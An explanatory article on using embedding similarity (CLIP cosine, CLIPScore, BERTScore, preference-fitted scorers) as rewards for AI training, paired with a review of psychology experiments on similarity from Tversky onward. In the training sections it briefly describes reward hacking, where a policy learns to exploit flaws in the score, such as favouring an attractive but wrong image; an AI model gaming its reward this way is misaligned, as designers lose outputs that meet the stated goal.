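# Embedding similarity as a reward, and the distinctions it misses

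## What is an embedding similarity reward and how is it computed?

An embedding similarity reward is a training signal for AI systems that measures how close an outcome came to a goal. The goal is usually a sentence, and the outcome may be an image, a video or text. A pretrained model turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the reward is how close the two embeddings are. Researchers have trained simulated robots, game-playing agents, image generators and language models with these rewards, and they also use the same scores to evaluate finished systems.

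Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, give the example of an agent that is told to "take the red pill" and takes the blue pill. The reward is computed only from two embeddings, one for the instruction and one for the agent's behaviour. These may be close together, since taking a blue pill has almost everything in common with taking a red one. The agent would then receive a false positive reward, which is a reward for an outcome that does not meet the goal. The example is an illustration rather than an experiment, and whether a particular model would make this mistake depends on how it learned its embeddings.

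Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the expected sum of rewards goes up, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The algorithm gets information about what the designer wants only through $r_t$. If the blue pill gets almost as much reward as the red one, the algorithm does almost nothing to make the policy distinguish between them.

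### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers that a model assigns to an image or a text so that related items lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries (512 in one common model), and the entries carry no labels such as "redness" or "number of dogs". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

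$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Suppose embeddings have two entries and length 1, and the goal is (0.6, 0.8). An outcome at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and an outcome at (0, 1) scores 0.8. A policy trained on this reward would therefore move toward the first outcome. But (0.352, 0.936), on the other side of the goal, also scores 0.96, because the cosine measures how far an outcome is from the goal but not the direction in which it differs. Replacing a pill with a capsule could therefore lower the reward by exactly as much as replacing red with blue, though the person who gave the instruction might care about only one of these changes.

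### How CLIP gets its embeddings

The model's training determines which outcomes have embeddings close to which goals. For images, the model is most often CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, found that most of the embedding-based rewards it reviewed rely on CLIP.

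CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which output vectors of the same size. Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million images from the web with their captions. Each training step encodes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine between every image vector and every caption vector. Of these $N^2$ pairings, $N$ are real and $N^2 - N$ are wrong. With their batch size of 32,768, each step has more than a billion wrong pairings. Training raises the cosines of the real pairs and lowers those of the wrong ones, which is why it is called contrastive training.

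Write $v_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $t_i$ for that of its caption, both scaled to length 1 so that the cosine is just $v_i \cdot t_i$. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, has one part for each direction. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets it out in full:

$$L_i^{I \to T} = -\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_i \cdot t_j / \tau)}, \qquad L_i^{T \to I} = -\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_j \cdot t_i / \tau)}$$

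$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( L_i^{I \to T} + L_i^{T \to I} \right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model picks the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it picks the right image for a given caption from all the images in the batch. The temperature $\tau$, which CLIP learns during training, controls how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect these probabilities. Suppose an image has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the only other one. At $\tau = 1$, the right caption gets a probability of about 0.52. At $\tau = 0.01$, it gets about 0.99995, so the loss for that image is close to zero and training on it barely changes the model.

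The wrong options, or negatives, are whatever else happened to be in the batch. This matters for rewards because training may not teach the embedding to encode details such as colour. If a photo of a red car is in a batch whose other captions describe dogs, bridges and birthday cakes, the word "car" is enough to identify the right caption, and the loss falls close to zero whether or not the embedding encodes "red". Colour starts to matter when the negatives include a car of another colour, which happens occasionally, by chance, in a batch of 32,768.

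### The main scores

For an agent with a camera, or a simulator that can draw the scene, the simplest reward is the cosine between what the camera shows and the task in words. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$r(s) = \cos\big(E_{\text{text}}(g),\, E_{\text{image}}(o_s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the state of the environment, $o_s$ the image of that state, $g$ the task description, and $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{image}}$ are CLIP's two encoders. One of their descriptions was "a humanoid robot kneeling". The text encoder processes that sentence once. The images pile up in a buffer as the robot moves, and at regular intervals the image encoder works through a batch of them and each gets its cosine as its reward.

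Klissarov and colleagues describe MineCLIP, a variant of this basic form for the game Minecraft. It compares the goal with the last 16 frames of play, because a task such as shearing a sheep takes time and a single frame may not show it. In another variant, the reward equals the similarity when it exceeds a threshold and is zero otherwise, which keeps small, meaningless similarities from adding up over an episode.

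CLIPScore applies the same cosine to image captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it for a caption embedding $c$ and an image embedding $v$ as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$$

The factor of 2.5 makes the score easier to read. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative one, and most values fell between zero and about 0.4. Multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. A raw CLIP cosine is therefore not a percentage of the goal achieved. A caption with a cosine of 0.30 is a fairly good match, and its scaled score is 0.75.

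When the outcome is a text and someone has already written a good answer, the score can compare text with text. BERTScore does this token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Older metrics such as BLEU count shared strings of words. With the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", as Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, point out. Their remedy is to give every token an embedding that depends on the sentence around it, and to match each token with the most similar token on the other side. For a reference with token embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a candidate with token embeddings $y_1, \dots, y_n$:

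$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Recall, $R$, goes down when the candidate leaves out something in the reference, and precision, $P$, goes down when it adds something the reference lacks. $F_1$ combines the two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference is "take red pill" and the candidate is "take blue pill". The two "take" tokens have a similarity of 0.98, the two "pill" tokens have 0.97, and "red" finds its best match in "blue" at 0.85. Precision, recall and $F_1$ all come to 0.93, so changing the word that matters most lowers the score by only 0.07 from that of an exact match. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more. If "red" had three times the weight of each other word, recall would fall slightly further, to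 0.90. They also rescale the scores, because even unrelated sentences score well above zero. They average the score over a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline $b$, and report $(R - b)/(1 - b)$ in place of $R$. With a baseline of 0.80, the candidate's 0.93 becomes 0.67. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change the order of the candidates.

A cruder method embeds each text whole and takes one cosine:

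$$r(a, a^*) = \cos(\text{emb}(a), \text{emb}(a^*))$$

where $a$ is the system's answer and $a^*$ the reference. Hessel and colleagues use this inside a variant of CLIPScore for images that already have human captions. It takes the candidate's best cosine with any of the references and combines it with the ordinary CLIPScore by a harmonic mean. Designers of training rewards often cut the cosine into steps. In *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), which trains a model to recognise emotions, one part of the reward pays 1 for a sentence-embedding cosine of 0.7 or more, 0.5 for a cosine from 0.5 up to 0.7, and nothing below that. The steps are meant to steady the training. They also mean that 0.69 and 0.70 differ by half the prize while 0.70 and 0.99 do not differ at all.

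### Why people use them

The alternatives are expensive. The simulator that Rocamonde and colleagues used comes with a reward for standing up, based on the height of the robot's centre of mass. It has none for kneeling, for the splits or for the lotus position, and writing one means working out by hand which joint angles count as a lotus position. The other standard route, learning a reward from people's judgments of the agent's behaviour, takes a large number of judgments. With CLIP a new task costs one sentence. (The human labour has not vanished, of course. It went into 400 million captions, whose writers had no robot in mind.)

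The reward is also fast to compute. Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image and caption pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card. A cosine also gives some signal at every step, whereas a reward for success alone stays at zero until the agent happens to reach the goal. Klissarov and colleagues attribute better exploration in Minecraft to this more frequent signal.

Embedding similarity scores are good measures of ordinary captions. On a collection of 17,000 expert ratings, CLIPScore reached a rank correlation of 0.512 with the human graders without using reference captions. SPICE, an established metric that did use them, reached 0.449. CLIPScore also detected many small errors. Hessel and colleagues gave it pairs of captions in which one had a single noun phrase swapped for a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and it scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time,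 where guessing would give 50%. So the blue pill example doesn't prove that embeddings can't register single-word changes. In those tests, though, the captions were fixed before scoring, and no system was optimizing for the score.

### Grading, choosing and training

How much a scoring error matters depends on how people use the score. In grading, the outputs already exist, so an error makes the reported score wrong but doesn't change the outputs. In an average over thousands of outputs, the errors partly cancel if they don't go too much in one direction.

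Using the score to choose between outputs puts more weight on it. A system produces several outputs for one request and keeps the one with the highest score. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) did this with a text-to-image model, varying the initial random noise and the wording around the user's prompt. This method only selects from images the model can already make, but it favours those whose scores are too high.

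In training, the outputs themselves change. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a model that watches a film clip, describes the scene, reasons about it and then speaks a character's next line. The description earns the highest CLIP cosine it reaches with any sampled frame. The line earns its BERTScore against a reference line. Two further rewards cover the format and the usefulness of the reasoning. The training method is GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for one prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average:

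$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Wang, Shi and colleagues normalise each of their four rewards this way and then take a weighted sum. Normalising cancels a linear rescaling such as BERTScore's, because only relative differences within the group remain. Training repeats the comparison thousands of times, each time shifting the policy slightly toward the higher-scoring outputs, so the policy can learn to exploit a flaw that would average out in grading. Reward hacking, which means gaining a high reward without doing what the designer intended, is mainly a danger of training. It differs from misspecification, where the best-scoring outcome would be the wrong one even if the policy found it and the score measured it perfectly.

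### Plain similarity and scorers fitted to preferences

Many of the scores that people call "CLIP-based" are no longer plain CLIP. HPSv2 and PickScore start from CLIP's weights and continue training on human choices between images. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, used 798,090 choices by paid annotators. Kirstain and colleagues collected more than half a million examples from people who were making images for themselves on a web application. The formula for the score hardly changes. For a prompt $p$ and an image $x$ it is still a product of two embeddings, and the new training asks that the image people preferred, $x_1$, should beat the other one, $x_2$:

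$$s(p, x) = \frac{\text{Enc}_{\text{txt}}(p) \cdot \text{Enc}_{\text{img}}(x)}{\tau}, \qquad L = -\log \frac{\exp s(p, x_1)}{\exp s(p, x_1) + \exp s(p, x_2)}$$

This is the same multiple-choice test with two options instead of thousands. Both options are images generated for the same prompt, so the wrong answer is close to correct rather than an unrelated image from the batch. When Kirstain and colleagues added the in-batch negatives back, the scorer became less accurate.

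| Scorer | Test set | Fitted scorer | Plain CLIP | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | its own | 83.3% | 65.1% | 78.1% |
| HPSv2 | ImageReward | 65.7% | 57.1% | 65.3% |
| PickScore | its own | 70.5% | 60.8% | 68.0% |

The percentages show how often each scorer agreed with the recorded human choice, and the human column shows how well one person's choices predict another's. The 83.3% is probably slightly too high, since Wu and colleagues tuned their training settings on that test set. ImageReward is the fairer check because it comes from outside their work, and there the gain over plain CLIP is about nine points. Guessing would score 56.8% on the PickScore test, which gives credit for ties, so plain CLIP was only four points better than chance.

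A plain CLIP cosine estimates whether a text and an image belong together, while HPSv2 and PickScore estimate which image people would pick, and people pick partly on looks. Wu and colleagues told their annotators to weigh both the match with the prompt and the attractiveness of the image, and acknowledged that the two can conflict. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose a prettier image than CLIP did, at times one less faithful to the prompt. Developers also use these scorers as rewards. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) names HPSv2 among the reward models that GRPO methods for image generation try to maximise. A generator trained that way could earn more for a beautiful blue pill than for a plain red one, even if the prompt specified red, because the scorer learned from human choices based partly on looks.

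## What do experiments show about how people judge similarity?

Psychologists modelled similarity as closeness in a space long before CLIP. They asked people to rate how similar pairs of items were, or counted how often people mistook one item for another, and then looked for an arrangement of points that placed similar items near each other. This works well for colours and musical tones, which vary along a few dimensions. Cosine similarity also represents similarity geometrically, but it compares directions instead of distances between points.

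If dissimilarity is a distance, written $\delta$, it has to satisfy three axioms:

$$\delta(a,b) \ge \delta(a,a) = 0 \qquad \text{(minimality)}$$

$$\delta(a,b) = \delta(b,a) \qquad \text{(symmetry)}$$

$$\delta(a,b) + \delta(b,c) \ge \delta(a,c) \qquad \text{(triangle inequality)}$$

Minimality means that every item is at distance zero from itself and no pair can be closer than that. Symmetry means that the distance from $a$ to $b$ equals the distance from $b$ to $a$. The triangle inequality means that going from $a$ to $c$ through $b$ is never shorter than going directly.

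In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky doubted all three, to different degrees. He called minimality "somewhat problematic" because people recognise some identical pairs as "the same" more often than others. In some experiments, they even mistake an item for a different one more often than they identify it correctly.

Tversky challenged the triangle inequality with an example adapted from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia have almost nothing in common. If the distance from Jamaica to Cuba is 2 and from Cuba to Russia is 3, the inequality puts Jamaica and Russia at most 5 apart, which seems too close. Tversky did not count this as a refutation, because ratings have no natural zero and adding a large enough constant to every distance always makes the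 inequality hold.

Tversky thought the symmetry axiom, that A is as similar to B as B is to A, was false. In "A is like B", A is the subject and B is the referent, and people don't treat the two roles as interchangeable. They say that a portrait resembles the person and that a son resembles his father, but rarely the reverse.

### The contrast model

Tversky's alternative does without a space. Each item is a set of features, $A$ for item $a$ and $B$ for item $b$, and similarity depends on what the sets share and on what each has alone. If the features of block letters are their straight strokes, E is more similar to F than to I, since E shares three strokes with F and only one with I. The formula is

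$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

Here $A \cap B$ is the set of features that $a$ and $b$ share, $A - B$ is the set that only $a$ has, and $B - A$ is the set that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is, so a vivid or familiar feature can count for more than a dull one. The weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero or more and depend on the task. Only shared features matter when $\alpha = \beta = 0$, while setting $\theta = 0$ and $\alpha = \beta = 1$ leaves only the differences and makes $-S$ behave like an ordinary distance.

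Tversky derived this formula from assumptions about how people rank pairs. One is that adding a shared feature, or removing an unshared one, makes two items more similar. Another is that the components contribute independently. He proved that if a ranking meets these assumptions and a few technical conditions, some choice of $f$ and weights reproduces the ranking.

To see when the model is symmetric, swap the two items and subtract. The shared features cancel:

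$$S(a,b) - S(b,a) = (\alpha - \beta)\,\big[f(B - A) - f(A - B)\big]$$

The difference is zero if $\alpha = \beta$, or if the two items' own features are equally salient. Tversky expected $\alpha = \beta$ when people are asked "how similar are $a$ and $b$ to each other?" When they are asked "how similar is $a$ to $b$?", he expected them to attend more to the subject, $a$, so that $\alpha > \beta$. People should then judge an item with few features of its own to be more similar to a prominent item than the prominent item is to it.

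In an example with invented numbers, a toy train and a real train share features worth 4. The toy has features of its own worth 1, and the real train has features of its own worth 6. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the similarity of the toy to the real train is 4 − 0.5 − 1.2 = 2.3, and the similarity of the real train to the toy is 4 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.8.

Tversky also tested whether the features people list for objects predict how similar the objects are rated. He had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, from bus to sled, while 40 others listed each vehicle's features, with 70 seconds per vehicle. Rated similarity correlated 0.68 with the number of shared features and −0.36 with the number of unshared ones. When he took into account how many people had mentioned each feature, the two measures together correlated 0.87 with rated similarity. That is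 a good fit given that different people made the lists and the ratings, though a feature can be easy to name without mattering much to similarity.

### Does the direction of a comparison matter?

Tversky's main test of symmetry used 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. For each pair, he asked 69 Israeli students whether they would rather say "A is similar to B" or "B is similar to A." For every pair, most of them put the less prominent country first. For instance, 66 of the 69 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse.

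Two further groups of 77 students rated the pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between groups. Ratings were higher, on average, when the prominent country was the referent. The difference was statistically reliable but small, at 0.42 of a point per person (Tversky and Gati, 1978, *Studies of Similarity*). Ratings for China and North Korea differed by about a point between the two orders, and a few pairs, such as Japan and the Philippines, showed the opposite effect. The order of the countries therefore had little effect on the ratings, even though nearly everyone agreed on which sentence sounded right.

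Confusion errors are harder to attribute to phrasing, because nobody has to interpret the word "similar". Tversky and Yoav Cohen showed 32 people pairs of block letters, flashing one letter after the other, and had them press a key to show whether the two were identical. One letter in each pair was a standard that the viewer knew in advance. In 19 pairs, one letter contained all the strokes of the other, as E contains F. For these pairs, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard was the letter with more strokes, compared with 12.4% when it was the one with fewer.

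Older data on Morse code, from 598 listeners, also show an asymmetry. On average, listeners confused two signals 3.3 percentage points more often when the shorter one came first. But Tversky had no independent reason to treat the first signal as the subject of the comparison, so the data are better evidence for the asymmetry than for his explanation of it.

Rating asymmetries were hard to reproduce. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) had 84 students rate the similarity of pairs of animals and countries on a 9-point scale. When the pairs came from one domain at a time, the animal pairs averaged 4.88 in both directions, and the country pairs averaged 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other. The five country pairs taken from Tversky's list showed no asymmetry either.

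A larger attempt, with 261 students and 30 varied pairs such as zebra and skunk, also failed, possibly because these students agreed less about which item of a pair was more prominent. On average 70% picked the same item, compared with 92% in the earlier work on countries. However, direction did influence the features students listed to justify their similarity ratings. They gave more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent, as expected if $\alpha > \beta$.

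Aguilar and Medin finally got a rating asymmetry by having each person rate both directions, one right after the other. Similarity averaged 4.22 when the prominent item was the referent and 3.97 when it was the subject. This procedure makes the direction easy to notice, but it may also lead people to think their answers should differ.

Both successful rating studies found effects of about two or three per cent of the scale, so a symmetric score would predict such ratings quite well. Tversky and Gati called the effects they found "relatively small" and said symmetry could serve as a first approximation. They compared this to surveyors' use of plane geometry over short distances, even though surveyors know the earth is round.

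### Do the other options matter?

Tversky also challenged fixed distances by arguing that similarity depends on context. He proposed that a feature counts for more when it helps sort the items under consideration, and he called this usefulness diagnosticity. The feature "real" doesn't help sort a set of actual animals, since they all have it. If a centaur and a mermaid are added to the set, "real" separates them from the other animals.

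In his best-known demonstration, Tversky asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, and the third country was Poland for one group and Norway for the other. With Poland on the list, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. With Norway instead, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky argued that people first sort the countries into groups. When Poland is on the list, it pairs naturally with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden. When Norway is on the list, it pairs with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary.

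The faces experiment had the same design. Groups of 50 people saw a drawing of a face with a neutral expression and picked the most similar of three other faces. Two of the three, one frowning and one smiling, were the same for every group. When the third face also smiled, 44% chose the frowning face and 42% chose the original smiling one. When the third face frowned, 12% chose the original frowning face and 80% chose the smiling one.

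Austria was an extreme case. Across all 20 sets of countries, the average shift was 9 percentage points. When Tversky and Gati instead asked people to rank the three countries, Sweden's share of first places moved by only 3 points and Hungary's by 15.

In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) describe a simpler explanation for such shifts, which they take from earlier work by Medin and others and call a substitution effect. Suppose some people always think Austria is most like a Scandinavian country. If the list includes Sweden and Poland, they all choose Sweden. If Norway replaces Poland, some of them choose Norway instead, so Sweden is chosen less often even though nobody's sense of similarity has changed.

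The published percentages give a rough idea of how much it could explain. Norway received 26% of the choices and Sweden 14%, for a total of 40%. Sweden received 49% when Norway was absent, which leaves a difference of 9 points, or about three people in a group of 35. It explains less of the result for faces. The extra frowning face received 8%, bringing the total for the two frowning faces to 20%, far below the 44% that one received when it was the only frowning face.

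Evers and Lakens tested this in four preregistered studies, with their methods and main analyses fixed in advance. People first chose the most similar item, as in the original experiments, and then ranked all three. The ranking shows whether someone puts Sweden above Hungary, even if they chose the other Scandinavian country first.

| Items | People | Shift in choices (points) | Shift in ranking (points) |
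|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 254 Dutch students | −6.3 and 0.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces | 202 US online workers | 13.8 and 22.7 | 17.5 |
| Countries | 198 Dutch students | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries | 201 US online workers | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Positive numbers are shifts in the direction Tversky predicted. The two figures for choices of faces are for the frowning and the smiling face, and the figures for countries are averages over all the sets.

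The pooled choices showed an effect of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.43), and the rankings showed an effect of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.25). Tversky's pattern of choices is therefore real but smaller than he found. Vote splitting may explain most of it, though diagnosticity may still have a small effect.

Unlike the other effects, the one in the second study remained almost as large after the correction. Evers and Lakens suggest that it could be a false positive, or that diagnosticity works only for features people can see. But the Dutch students saw the same drawings and showed no effect.

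Another of Tversky and Gati's experiments avoids the problem, because people rated pairs instead of splitting their votes between options. The pairs were neighbouring countries, such as Italy and Switzerland. Some people saw only European pairs or only American ones, and others saw a mixture. In a mixed list, "European" distinguishes some countries from others, so two European countries should seem more alike. Ratings were 0.57 of a point higher in the mixed lists, on a 20-point scale. The increase appeared in 11 of the 16 pairs and was just about statistically significant.

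### More similar and more different

People usually give opposite answers when asked which of two pairs is more similar and which is more different. When Tversky collected ratings of similarity and of difference for 21 pairs of countries, the correlation between them was −0.98.

To find exceptions, he set a well-known pair of countries against a less familiar pair. One group of 30 people chose the more similar pair, and another 30 chose the more different pair. Given West and East Germany against Ceylon and Nepal, 67% of the first group picked the two Germanys as more similar, and 70% of the second group picked them as more different.

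The contrast model allows one pair to be judged both more similar and more different than another if people give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference. For example, East and West Germany might have shared features worth 8 and unshared features worth 6, while Ceylon and Nepal have 3 and 2. If similarity is twice the shared features minus the unshared ones, the Germanys score 10 and the other pair scores 4. If difference is the unshared features minus half the shared ones, the scores are 2 and 0.5. The Germanys score higher on both because people know more about them, and so count more shared and more unshared features.

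Majorities in both groups picked the well-known pair in six of the 20 sets and the obscure pair in none. On average, the two groups' percentages for the well-known pair added up to 113.5, whereas they would add up to 100 if the groups had given exactly opposite answers. A habit of picking the more familiar names, whatever the question, would also push the total above 100, and this design doesn't rule that out.

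### Similar in what respect?

These experiments all rest on the assumption that it makes sense to ask how similar two things are. The philosopher Nelson Goodman rejected that assumption in a 1972 essay. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner quote his description of similarity as "a pretender, an imposter, a quack" and explain his reasoning in *Respects for Similarity* (1993).

Any two things share endlessly many properties and differ in endlessly many others, so counting matches can't show how similar they are until someone decides which properties matter. If Mary says that John is similar to Bill, her listener may have no idea what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players. Once she has said that, the word "similar" adds no information.

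Tversky and Gati accepted that similarity is relative but thought that it "varies in a lawful manner", which would be enough for a science of similarity. Medin and colleagues went further and gave two replies to Goodman.

People use similarity to infer properties they haven't observed. Someone who meets an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake has good reason to keep away, because its many matching properties together suggest that it is also venomous. Replacing "similar" with a list of the known matches would lose this inference. Even a list of all the relevant properties wouldn't explain how the mind combines many matches into one judgment.

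Their other reply is that people do not need to choose the respects beforehand, because comparing two things helps them choose. When Medin and colleagues informally asked people to list properties of candy bars, nobody mentioned that cinemas sell them, but when people compared candy bars with popcorn, this was the shared property they named most often.

They tested the idea with ambiguous drawings. One drawing could be seen as an object with three prongs or with four. It had two compan drawings, one clearly with three prongs and the other clearly with four. Each of 24 students saw the ambiguous drawing beside only one companion and typed in their similarities and differences. Across all the ambiguous sets, an average of 15.75 descriptions fitted the companion shown and 4.86 fitted the other one. The companion therefore influenced which features people saw in the drawing, but only when the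 features were ambiguous. When they were unmistakable, people mostly mentioned the features that differed between the two drawings.

In another experiment, 63 students rated how similar pairs of words were on a 9-point scale, with each pair shown either alone or with a third word. Black and white scored 2.2 alone. When the students rated black against both white and red, the score for black and white rose to 4.0, while the score for black and red rose only from 4.2 to 4.9. Medin and colleagues think that people who see only black and white notice that they are opposites, and that adding red makes people notice what black and white have in common as shades without colour.

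The students rated sunrise as more similar to sunbeam than to sunset when they judged the pairs separately (5.2 against 4.6), but as more similar to sunset when they saw all three words (6.4 against 5.7). No single set of distances can produce both orders. Vote splitting can't explain the reversal either, since each pair got its own rating. However, the order reversed in only two of the eight sets of opposites, and a parallel test with metaphors such as skin and bark did not quite match the predictions.

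The same work raises a difficulty for the contrast model. Suppose one person wears a black-and-white striped shirt and red-and-green checked trousers, and another wears a black-and-white checked shirt and red-and-green striped trousers. If we match shirt with shirt, the colours agree but the patterns differ, and if we match stripes with stripes, the patterns agree but the colours differ. A bare list of features such as "striped" and "red" doesn't indicate which match to prefer.

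Medin and colleagues use the term "alignment" for pairing up the parts of two items, and they argue that people look for the pairing that makes the best sense overall. In one of their earlier experiments, an extra match in a relation, such as two figures having the same shape as each other, counted for more when the items already matched in other relations. This result conflicts with the simple version of the contrast model, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount.

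The experiments support Goodman's claim that similarity depends on the respects in which things are compared, and that these respects change. But the changes were partly predictable from what people were comparing, which counts against his conclusion that similarity is empty.

### Geometric models with adjustable parts

Defenders of distance models answered Tversky by adding to them. Carol Krumhansl's model of 1978 includes how crowded the space is around each point. Writing $h(a)$ for the density of items near $a$, the adjusted distance is

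$$\bar{\delta}(a,b) = \delta(a,b) + u\,h(a) + v\,h(b)$$

Two points in a crowded region are then less similar than two points equally far apart in a sparse one. If $u$ and $v$ differ, the adjusted distance also depends on the direction of comparison.

Robert Nosofsky, whose 1991 defence of geometric models Aguilar and Medin mention, traced many asymmetries to bias attached to single items. A little algebra shows why this is plausible. If saliences simply add up, then $f(A - B) = f(A) - f(A \cap B)$, and the contrast model becomes

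$$S(a,b) = (\theta + \alpha + \beta)\,f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A) - \beta f(B)$$

The first term is symmetric, so all the asymmetry comes from the other two, each of which depends on only one item. A distance model with an added number for each item can produce the same kind of asymmetry. A finding like the one for North Korea and China is therefore consistent with both feature and distance models.

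For context, Nosofsky's models put a weight on each dimension, representing how much attention it gets:

$$\delta_w(a,b) = \sum_k w_k\,|a_k - b_k|$$

We can score each country 0 or 1 on location and on political system, with weights for the two that add up to 1. Austria is (0, 0). Sweden differs from it only in location, so it is (1, 0), and 1970s Hungary differs only in political system, so it is (0, 1). If political system has a weight of 0.8, Sweden is 0.2 away from Austria and Hungary is 0.8 away. If location has a weight of 0.8, the distances swap.

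Changing weights also explain the Jamaica example. Suppose the first coordinate is location and the second is politics, with Jamaica at (0, 0), Cuba at (0, 1) and Russia at (1, 1). Jamaica and Cuba are at distance 0 when judged by location alone, as are Cuba and Russia when judged by politics alone. Jamaica and Russia are at distance 1 for any weights that sum to 1. The triangle inequality holds for any fixed set of weights, and it fails here only because people changed the weights between comparisons.

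With this flexibility, the positions of the points no longer determine the answer on their own. Someone has to supply the weights or estimate them from people's judgments, and they may differ for each new list of options or wording of the question. The contrast model has the same problem, since its $f$ and its three weights also vary with the task. Tversky proposed diagnosticity to explain how they vary, but the evidence for it is now weak. Medin and colleagues proposed the process of comparison instead, but they describe it only in outline and give no formula for the weights.

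## What does a cosine score leave out, and when does that matter for a goal?

A cosine score has none of the adjustable weights used in psychologists' models of similarity. After training, the cosine between two embeddings is fixed, whatever the designer wants to compare. A designer who uses it as a reward therefore gives up some control over the comparison, though not because cosine is symmetric.

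### Missing and extra features

A reward measures how similar each of many outcomes is to one goal. It never uses the similarity of the goal to an outcome, so a measure that scored that direction differently would still rank the outcomes the same way.

The main distinction a cosine score leaves out is between an outcome that lacks something the goal asked for and one that contains something the goal didn't mention. For most goals, a missing feature is much worse than an extra one. Unlike cosine, the contrast model has a separate weight for each.

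Suppose someone asks for a picture of a table, a lamp, a cat and a red cup. A crowded picture shows all four, along with a rug, a plant, a clock, a chair and a window that nobody minds. A sparse picture shows the table, the lamp and the cat, but no cup. Write each picture as a vector with a 1 for every feature it has and a 0 for every feature it lacks. If an outcome shares $k$ features with the goal, misses $m$ and adds $e$ extras, then

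$$\cos = \frac{k}{\sqrt{(k+m)(k+e)}}$$

The crowded picture scores 4/√(4 × 9) = 0.667 and the sparse one scores 3/√(4 × 3) = 0.866, so the picture without the cup scores higher.

Swapping $m$ and $e$ leaves the formula unchanged, so cosine treats missing and extra features alike. For a goal with $n$ features, leaving one out lowers the score exactly as much as adding $n/(n-1)$ extras. That is 1.33 extras here, and the number approaches one as goals include more features. Adding two harmless features to a complete picture therefore lowers the score more than leaving out the cup.

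In the contrast model, if the outcome is the subject of the comparison and the goal is the referent, $\alpha$ weights the extras and $\beta$ weights the missing features. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 2$, the crowded picture scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and the sparse one scores 3 − 2 = 1. Each required feature is worth 3 points, 1 for the match and 2 for avoiding the penalty, while each extra subtracts 0.1, so it would take more than 30 extras to outweigh the cup.

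Tversky also described a ratio model, which uses the same ingredients but keeps the score between 0 and 1:

$$S(a,b) = \frac{f(A \cap B)}{f(A \cap B) + \alpha f(A - B) + \beta f(B - A)}$$

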